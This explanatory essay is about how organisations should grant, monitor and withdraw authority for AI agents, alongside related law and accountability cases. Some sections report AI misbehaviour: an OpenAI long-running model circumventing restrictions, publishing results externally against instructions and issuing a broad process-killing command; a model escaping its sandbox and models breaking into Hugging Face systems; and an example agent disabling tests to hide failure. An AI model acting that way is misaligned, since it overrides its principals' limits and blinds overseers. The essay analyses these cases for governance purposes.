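Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list 11 properties of a task that affect how to delegate it. For refunds, the most useful are criticality, verifiability and reversibility.

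A single wrong refund costs the shop about $40, so criticality is low unless the agent repeats the mistake. Verifiability depends on the claim. A courier's tracking record usually settles whether a parcel arrived, but a photo of a broken lamp doesn't show who broke it. Reversibility depends on the decision. The shop can still pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it will rarely recover money from one it wrongly paid. But a wrongly refused customer may just shop elsewhere, and the shop may never learn of the mistake.

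Payments that are easy to check but hard to reverse should be checked before they are made. The agent therefore starts by reading each claim and recommending a decision, while staff decide and pay. The agent has no credential for the payment system.

Other properties on the list can justify a lower starting level. Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference, as when the shop considers a goodwill refund. Contextuality is how much background a task needs and how sensitive that background is. An agent that needs a customer's full history can leak more than one that needs only a tracking number.

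Tomašev and colleagues also borrow from contingency theory, which holds that no single way of organising work suits every situation. They conclude that oversight should change with the task. Fixed checks may be enough in stable conditions, while uncertain work needs people who can step in when a problem comes up. Their proposed framework has not been tested, so there is no evidence yet that companies that follow it choose better starting levels of authority.

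### What the agent has to show before promotion

The shop should write down its test before the trial starts. Otherwise, a manager who likes the agent can find a reason in almost any results to give it more authority.

Over the first month, staff pick 400 claims at random and decide each one before they see the agent's recommendation, because seeing it first might lead them to agree with it. By the earlier rule for when reviews are worthwhile, a $1 review that catches 80% of errors pays for itself only if the agent gets more than about 3.1% of claims wrong. If staff find six or fewer errors in the 400 claims, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 3.1%.

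Suppose the agent makes six errors in the sample, all on the 100 damage claims and none on the 300 lost parcels. It passes overall, with an error rate of 1.5%, but it gets 6% of damage claims wrong. The shop should therefore promote it for lost parcels only.

Holmström (2026) argues in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that success at one step of a workflow is weak evidence about the next step, even when the two look alike. This is a general reason to test each kind of work separately. He builds on an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' speed and quality on some tasks but made them less likely to get another one right.

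A log of staff approvals wouldn't be an adequate test, because reviewers miss errors. Some of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues even misread evidence they had gathered themselves. The shop should count only claims that somebody has checked against the records.

After promotion, the agent refunds a lost parcel without staff approval if the refund is under $100 and the courier's record confirms the loss. About 60 claims a day qualify. Staff still decide all other claims, and they make every refusal.

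### Watching for decline and stepping back

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. The shop can use all three. Its payment system enforces a daily cap at all times, staff audit 20 of the agent's refunds each week, and a complaint or a change at the courier leads to an extra check.

The shop also has to decide how many errors in the weekly audit should count as a warning. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, a sample of 20 will contain at least one error in about 18% of weeks, so acting on a single error would cause frequent false alarms. A threshold of two errors would be reached in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the true rate rises to 10%, that threshold would be reached in 61% of weeks, giving the shop an 85% chance of noticing within two weeks.

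Suppose the courier starts marking parcels as "lost" when they are only delayed at a depot. The agent then pays for parcels that arrive two days later, and its error rate rises to 10%, even though neither the model nor its instructions have changed. The payment system's check doesn't catch these mistakes because it reads the same faulty record.

When an audit finds two errors, the shop withdraws the payment credential and the agent goes back to making recommendations. Staff then review 60 more claims a day, which costs $60. If the withdrawal was unnecessary, the shop loses at most $60 a day, whereas leaving the agent in charge at a 10% error rate would cost $240 a day in wrong refunds. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for withdrawing authority than for granting it. The shop can withdraw authority only if it keeps enough staff who know how to do the work.

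The agent may not have to lose all its authority. It could keep paying claims for parcels that have been missing for more than two weeks, since few of those are merely delayed. For other claims, it has to pass a new test on those made since the courier's change, because the records now mean something different and the 300 earlier successes are little evidence of how well it will interpret them.

### How corrections hide an agent's errors

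A company can follow all these steps and still promote a failing agent if it scores the wrong thing. If people correct an agent's errors before anyone scores the results, the score reflects the agent and its reviewers together, and good reviewers can hide the agent's decline. Azevedo (2026) calls this "masking" in *Minimal Oversight*.

Let e be the agent's error rate and d the share of errors that reviewers correct. The share of results still wrong after review is then e × (1 − d). Here is what a shop that reviews every claim might see:

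| Situation | Agent's errors | Share reviewers catch | Claims corrected | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| The agent gets worse | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| The agent gets worse and reviewers tire | 4% | 45% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

If the agent makes five times as many errors but reviewers still catch the same share of them, the share of claims that are correct after review falls only from 99.8% to 99%. A manager who sees 99% may decide that the agent no longer needs reviewers, but without them one claim in ten would be wrong.

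Azevedo measures masking by dividing the success rate after correction by the rate before it. In his example, the agent scores 66.7% before correction, reviewers catch 70% of its errors, and the corrected score is 90%. The ratio is 1.35, so the agent looks 35% better than its own score. Part of that gap arises because he discounts old evidence towards zero, which lowers the agent's score to 66.7% even though it is right 80% of the time. Without the discount, the corrected score would be 94% and the ratio about 1.18.

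In simulations by Azevedo, an independent researcher, a policy that relied on the corrected score gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulated agents were built on the same assumptions as his theory, so the figure isn't an estimate for real companies, and he acknowledges that he hasn't tested the theory in production. The basic problem doesn't depend on the simulations, though, because it follows from the arithmetic.

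His remedy is to record results before and after correction wherever one agent or person hands work to another, and to base authority on the uncorrected results. The shop would score the agent's original recommendation, even if an employee later changed it.

A manager who only counts reviewers' corrections can miss a large rise in errors, as the last row of the table shows. The agent's error rate has doubled and reviewers catch half as large a share of errors, so they still correct 1.8% of claims, but 11 times as many errors reach customers. Azevedo lists changes in reviewers' performance as a threat to measurement, but his simulations keep the share of errors they catch fixed. To detect such a rise, someone has to carefully check a random sample of the agent's uncorrected decisions, including ones that reviewers approved. Planting known errors, as described earlier, would show whether the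 reviewers have become less attentive.

The uncorrected score also helps the shop decide how much review it can drop. Let r be the share of claims the agent gets right by itself and t the share the shop wants right after review. If the shop picks claims for review at random, Azevedo's formula for the smallest share it must review is

(t − r) / ((1 − r) × d)

The agent gets 94% of damage claims right. If the shop wants 98% and reviewers catch 80% of errors, reviewers have to check at least 83% of these claims. Skipping the other 17% would save little work, so the shop may as well keep reviewing them all until the agent improves.

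Masking can also build up when agents pass work to each other. If staff correct one agent's output before a second agent uses it, the second agent's results depend on corrections that don't appear in its record. In a simulated chain of five agents, Azevedo's ratio rose from 1.77 for the first agent to 2.20 for the last. He recommends improving the early stages first, since every later stage benefits.

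### Putting the grant in writing

The shop's rules are easy to forget or stretch if nobody writes them down. Holmström proposes a "delegation contract", an internal, non-binding record of what an agent may do in one workflow. The contract sets one of three tiers, which he illustrates with an agent that answers customers' billing questions.

At the advisory tier, the agent drafts a reply and an employee sends it. Under conditional automation, the agent may send a standard reply about an invoice only if the account records match, the company has approved the wording and nothing unusual has come up. Under delegated execution, it may also close a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, but it can't waive charges or change payment terms.

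Holmström treats each move to a higher tier as a new authorisation, which needs its own evidence, permissions and monitoring. The contract names the manager who is accountable for the arrangement and the people who can suspend it. It also lists conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over the case, such as contradictory records, signs of fraud or a customer in financial hardship. Technical and risk reviewers must also sign for the two higher tiers. He considers a contract unnecessary for casual uses such as brainstorming, and insufficient alone for irreversible legal or financial actions.

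The worst position in Holmström's scheme is a capable agent with no agreed limits, because its usefulness encourages the company to expand its role before anyone has decided what it may do. But a contract doesn't enforce those limits any more than an instruction in a prompt does, so the agent's credentials have to match the contract's terms. Some of the suggested conditions are weak. For example, "low confidence" is a poor signal if the agent is confident when it is wrong. Holmström also recommends tracking how often staff override the agent, but that rate can stay flat when the agent and staff both get worse.

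Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" issued by an outside body rather than by the company that uses the agent. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit such as METR, would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate.

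One proposed test, called assisted evaluation, first has the agent attempt a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, testers repeat the tasks and add help in stages, starting with simple approvals. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to reach the threshold. This would tell a buyer how much of a person's time the agent needs. But an agent that acts alone and often gets things wrong could fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though nothing makes it stop and ask. The level also doesn't measure how much harm the failures do, which a delegator would need to know.

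A certificate from an outside body could help a small shop that can't test an agent properly itself. It can't replace the shop's own trial, because the outside body doesn't know the shop's customers, its courier or how much the agent's mistakes would cost the shop.

Neither Holmström nor Feng and colleagues report a trial of their proposal, but a similar record has had a small evaluation. In *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Buiting (2026) designed a "Delegation Decision Artefact" that sorts an agent's possible actions into permitted, prohibited and requiring escalation. It also records the company's reasons and what changes should prompt a review. Under Buiting's method, a company that can't monitor an action narrows the agent's authority.

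Buiting asked consulting directors at the IT company CGI about the problem. Six answered a questionnaire and three attended a shortened discussion. They rated their familiarity with AI agents at 4.8 out of five, but the readiness of existing processes to govern what agents may do at 2.7. Buiting found that nobody at CGI was responsible for the three tasks closest to an agent's daily operation: turning a proposal into specific limits, monitoring those limits and approving the authority. The answers suggest that some practitioners recognise the problem, but answers from six people at one company can't show that the record would prevent mistakes, and Buiting didn't test it on a live system.

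| Document | Issued by | What it limits | What triggers a new review | Evaluation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation contract | The company using the agent | Actions in one workflow | A change in the model, instructions, data, tools or policy; an incident; a shift in overrides | None |
| Autonomy certificate | An outside body | The agent's highest level of autonomy | A change in the agent's specifications or surroundings | None |
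| Delegation Decision Artefact | The company using the agent | Actions in one deployment | A change that meets criteria set in advance | Six questionnaires and one discussion; no live test |

### What should reset a grant

Under all three proposals, a company must renew an agent's authority when circumstances change. How much the agent has to prove again should depend on the change.

A new model version may be better on average and still fail on claims that the old one handled well. The shop can test the new version on the 400 claims from the original trial, whose right answers it already knows, without letting it pay anyone. This test is cheap and quick, and it will reveal large losses in accuracy. Because the sample doesn't cover every kind of fraud, the shop should also audit more refunds for the first few weeks. It can take these steps only if it knows the version has changed, which is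 a reason to choose a supplier that announces new versions or lets customers stay on an old one.

A new kind of task, such as negotiating with suppliers, should start again at the lowest level, whatever the agent's record on lost parcels.

A new tool can make existing authority more dangerous even if the task stays the same. Suppose the shop lets the agent that handles refunds change delivery addresses too. A fraudster could persuade it to redirect a parcel, then claim a refund when the courier can't find the parcel at the original address. The shop therefore has to test the two powers together. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew a certificate after such a change, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

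A faster procedure matters because full retesting can lead to under-delegation. If a supplier releases a new version every month and the shop spends a month testing each one, the agent will never get past making recommendations.

A grant should also expire even if nobody notices a change. To estimate how long a system can run before someone has to intervene, Azevedo divides its margin above the minimum acceptable quality by the rate at which quality declines. If the refund agent is right 99% of the time, the shop's minimum is 96.9%, and accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points a month, the shop has about seven months. The formula overestimated the time by about 20% in Azevedo's simulations, so the shop should review the grant well before the seven months are up. The formula also assumes a gradual decline, so it would have given no warning of the courier's sudden change.

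### OpenAI's suspension of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company withdrew a model's authority and then restored part of it. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given some of its staff access to it. It had gone through the company's usual evaluations, but in use it behaved in ways they hadn't captured. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user. In one case, it published results outside the company despite an instruction to post them only internally.

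OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole session, because a series of actions can break a limit even if each action looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

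Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring. In July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

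OpenAI acted on early evidence, fixed specific faults and restored only limited access, much as the refund procedure would require. But it published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how many actions the safeguards missed. The replays couldn't exactly recreate the original sessions, and the model might not have attempted the same thing twice. OpenAI also graded the severity of its own model's failures, and it gave a low rating to a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

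The case also shows why a company should limit access during a trial even after a model has passed its tests. OpenAI says limited, monitored use revealed problems that its evaluations had missed. Some of the unwanted actions still happened during that use, so such a trial is safe only if the company can tolerate the failures it is trying to discover.

In August, OpenAI took a similar step in its model development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. This suggests that a few weeks without a serious incident are weak grounds for expanding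 a model's authority, especially while the company is still discovering what its models can do, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to restore access to the long-running model.

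## Rules on delegation and who answers for the result

A company that raises an agent's authority in stages is following its own rules, which it can drop if they become inconvenient, but for some decisions the law also sets limits. Most of these limits protect the people a decision affects, such as a loan applicant or an employee facing dismissal. They seldom forbid automation outright, but they restrict how far an organisation may leave the decision to software alone.

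### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It binds any company or public body that decides why and how to use personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

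An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

Because of the word "solely", an organization could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the software decides. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 disallow this and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But a reviewer can have both and still miss most errors, as the experiments on human approval showed.

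A second dodge is to split the work between two firms. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. According to the judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and wouldn't say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that heard her case pointed out that if the lender alone makes the decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

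In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court wanted to close the gap in protection that would open if the score were only a preparatory step, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. It relied on the finding, which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes, that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

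In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, but the score had most of the real authority. The ruling makes the law follow real authority, which seems right, but it leaves the boundary vague. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on them. If it refuses 60%, a court would have to look at what else the bank considered. The ruling didn't ban credit scores, because national law can authorise them. The German court seriously doubted that the relevant German law did so validly.

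Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft of the member states' compromise no longer contained this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* says talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The current Article 22 applies until Parliament and the member states adopt a new law.

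### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

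Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. Deployers must also inform people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

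None of these duties apply yet. Those for most high-risk uses were to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the amendment's adoption to 29 June 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert, the duty to inform people about decisions is among those with a new fixed date.

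Green's criticism of oversight policies applies to many of these rules. A deployer can appoint a trained overseer with full authority and still not know what share of errors she catches, because Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to measure it. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak defence against it. The requirement that overseers be able to stop the system is more useful, since it at least rules out a reviewer with no power to refuse.

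The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so the duties that apply to an agent can change with its task. An agent that sorts ordinary email isn't high-risk, but it may become so if its owner asks it to rank job applications. A coding agent that deletes a company's database would normally fall outside the duties for high-risk systems, however large the loss.

### California's law on automated dismissals

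On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which binds private and public employers from 1 July 2027. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

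The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can ask for a description of her data that the system used.

The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over it. Once someone has shown that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees, who could hardly prove the opposite because the evidence is in their employer's files.

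The reviewer can corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, which may be a bigger weakness. Suppose a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for two hours a day, and the software recommends dismissing him. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same idle hours. The law allows other evidence, such as witness interviews or the employee's work, but it doesn't require any.

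The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager three hours at $50 an hour, it costs $150, so an employer who considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews if the state penalised fewer than 30% of violations. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier. But CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed the bill's clause letting workers sue for damages, so enforcement is left to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

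The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors too, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the new law, a California employer may still rely on software alone to reject a job applicant, unless another law prevents it.

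### Singapore's framework for agents

The European and Californian rules cover many kinds of automated decisions, while Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The authority updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

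Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. In practice, an organisation should choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. These steps resemble the staged procedure in the last section.

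The framework is meant for every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that use someone else's agent. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If a company ignores the framework and its agent harms someone, a court might reasonably ask why the company skipped precautions that the government had published.

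| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, apart from three exceptions | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Systems that people can oversee, and competent people to oversee them | Adopted; duties start in December 2027 |
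| California SB 947 | Public and private employers | Human corroboration of dismissals and discipline that rest primarily on software | Signed; applies from July 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it advises organisations that deploy agents | Limits on agents, and approval points that the organisation sets in advance | Published; voluntary |

### A company that had to answer for its chatbot

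After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada didn't allow claims after travel, as another page on its site explained. Moffatt bought his tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

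British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

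The tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. That isn't quite the same as ruling that the chatbot's promise bound the company, which is how people often describe the case. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

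### How far agency law fits an AI agent

When a person acts for someone else, the law of agency determines who is bound. Suppose an online shop lets a clerk give refunds of up to $100, and the clerk promises a customer $400. The clerk has no actual authority to promise that much. But if the shop had him handle refunds, and the customer reasonably believed he could decide the amount, the shop may still be bound. This rule, called apparent authority, protects people who can't see an organisation's internal limits.

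The same result makes sense for an AI agent, since a customer can't see a limit in the agent's instructions either, but the legal basis is different. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, because only a person can be an agent. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A shop that lets software make offers is therefore likely to be bound by them, at least if the customer didn't know something had gone wrong.

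Rules made for human employees and agents don't fully fit AI. An employer usually answers for an employee's wrong, such as careless driving, but a program can't be careless in the legal sense. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts compare the program's conduct with that expected of a reasonable person. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to pay compensation himself. An AI agent has no money, so the victim can seek compensation only from the people and companies involved with it.

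Employers can sometimes escape liability when an employee was pursuing his own business. Someone who delegates to an AI agent might similarly argue that it ignored its instructions. This defence should rarely work if the law treats the agent as a tool. The owner of a machine that malfunctions can't argue that it was pursuing its own business, although he may be able to show that he chose and maintained it carefully.

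A software supplier can be an agent even if the software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the supplier of a tool that employers used to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed because the applicant had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable.

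Suppliers can also be held responsible under product liability law. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim compensation, for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data. If an agent deleted a company's live database, the company would have to rely on its contracts, as PocketOS would have had to in its dispute with Cursor and Railway.

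### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of a government giving too much authority to software. The software used no modern AI, only a simple automated rule that compared two sets of records and did some division. The case is still useful because a Royal Commission (2023) investigated who decided what and published its findings at length.

From 2015 to 2019 the welfare department used the scheme to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office only had income for longer periods, often a whole year. When the department's and the tax office's records disagreed and the person didn't supply payslips, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

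Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. He truthfully reported no income while on benefits. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, he would appear to owe A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though he owes nothing.

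Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. The scheme removed most of this work, and the people accused had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some never received the letters. According to reports at the time, the department also went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week.

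Averaging also had no proper legal basis. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had warned that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The department went ahead, and the government ended the practice only after people challenged their debts in court.

According to the Federal Court's 2021 figures, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

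The government cancelled the debts, repaid the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers, including the people the scheme harmed, bear these costs, so the payments put little pressure on the officials who designed it.

Individuals faced milder consequences. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who by then had also served as prime minister, rejected the finding. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't punish those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed its decision in February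 2025.

A human check would probably have caught many of Robodebt's false debts because, unlike the subtle errors that reviewers overlook in other cases, one could be disproved with a single payslip. But at least one compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, noticed the fault and wrote to the head of the department about it in 2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Restoring the officers' checks would have helped only if someone senior had been willing to act on what they found.

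### The nearest person takes the blame

After an automated system fails, investigators often find a person who could in theory have prevented the failure. Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this person may get the blame even if they had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technical system and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

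One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed operators who had acted on the instrument readings.

A later case is harder to judge. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US safety investigators named her distraction as the immediate cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to prevent the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

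Vasquez neglected her duty to watch the road, so she bore some responsibility. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and convicting her didn't change that. A fair judgment in such cases depends on what the person could see, how much time she had, and whether she was free to stop the system. A clerk who approves 500 agent payments a day may have too little information and too little time to check each one. If one of them turns out to be a $50,000 mistake, the log will show her name but not that of the manager who set her workload.

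Naming reviewers can therefore weaken accountability as well as strengthen it. Holmström's delegation contract partly reduces this risk because it also names the manager who granted the authority.

### Whether a machine that learns leaves nobody responsible

Elish is concerned with blame that falls on the wrong person, while Matthias (2004) argues in *The Responsibility Gap* that sometimes there is no right person to blame. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. If it then does harm, neither can fairly be blamed, and nor can the machine. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

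The usual reply is that responsibility begins with the decision to grant authority. The shop in the last section couldn't know which refunds its agent would get wrong, but it expected some errors and let the agent pay anyway, within limits. An employer is in much the same position, since it can't predict which employee will make which mistake. Mateescu writes that delegation redistributes responsibility rather than removing it. He adds that users must really have authorised what an agent does, and that default settings or a broad consent form don't count as authorisation.

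The reply works well for errors that a delegator could have expected, but less well for failures that nobody had seen before or that many people each contributed to slightly. The person who grants authority may also not know how much she is granting, as with the access token at PocketOS. In such cases it seems fairer to place more of the responsibility on the company that designed the tool and could have warned her.

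Blame and compensation also need separate rules. Even if nobody deserves blame, someone has to bear the loss, and it makes sense to choose the party that can reduce the risk. Suppose the company that pays its suppliers through an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 loses $50,000 on each wrong payment, and the supplier loses another $20,000. A $2 review that catches 35% of errors saves an average of $2.45 per payment if both losses count, but only $1.75 if the company ignores the supplier's. The company will therefore pay for the review only if it has to cover both losses.

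### An agent that has nothing to lose

Employers can trust people with authority partly because people have something to lose. An engineer who abuses her access may lose her job and reputation, and she knows this before she acts. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this safeguard doesn't carry over to AI agents. An AI agent has no job or reputation to lose, and although its operators can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down afterwards, that prospect doesn't deter it when it acts.

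DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen the program's accuracy requirements or switch off the test that revealed the problem. Either change would let the simulation finish but would hide evidence the scientists need. A scientist who did this on purpose would risk her career.

He thinks better prediction doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may foresee that a shortcut will hide an error and still take it if its training or task rewards finishing. He also considers giving AI systems something to lose, such as an interest in continuing to operate, but advises against it because they might resist shutdown or hide their faults to keep their authority.

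One objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment; we hold the airline and the manufacturer responsible, and they have plenty to lose. DeBardeleben partly accepts this. He agrees that the deployer is responsible, and he criticises the claim that OpenAI's models "went rogue" when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced exploits, had reduced their tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. But he points out that liability affects what an agent does only through the precautions the company takes beforehand. The threat of a fine can prevent a ruined simulation only if it leads the company to set narrow permissions, require independent review and keep the agent's actions reversible.

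His practical advice is therefore much the same as least privilege and separate review, which already have good arguments for them. He adds a reason not to treat a trustworthy record as a full substitute for those limits. However, he doesn't measure how much the fear of consequences improves human conduct, and he concedes that the pressure is often weak. Fear can also do harm, since an employee afraid of punishment may conceal a mistake. The officials behind Robodebt had careers to protect when they kept the scheme going.

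### Whether delegating makes people less honest

Consequences may also deter people less when they delegate. Someone who would be ashamed to lie may feel less uneasy if a machine lies for her. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025).

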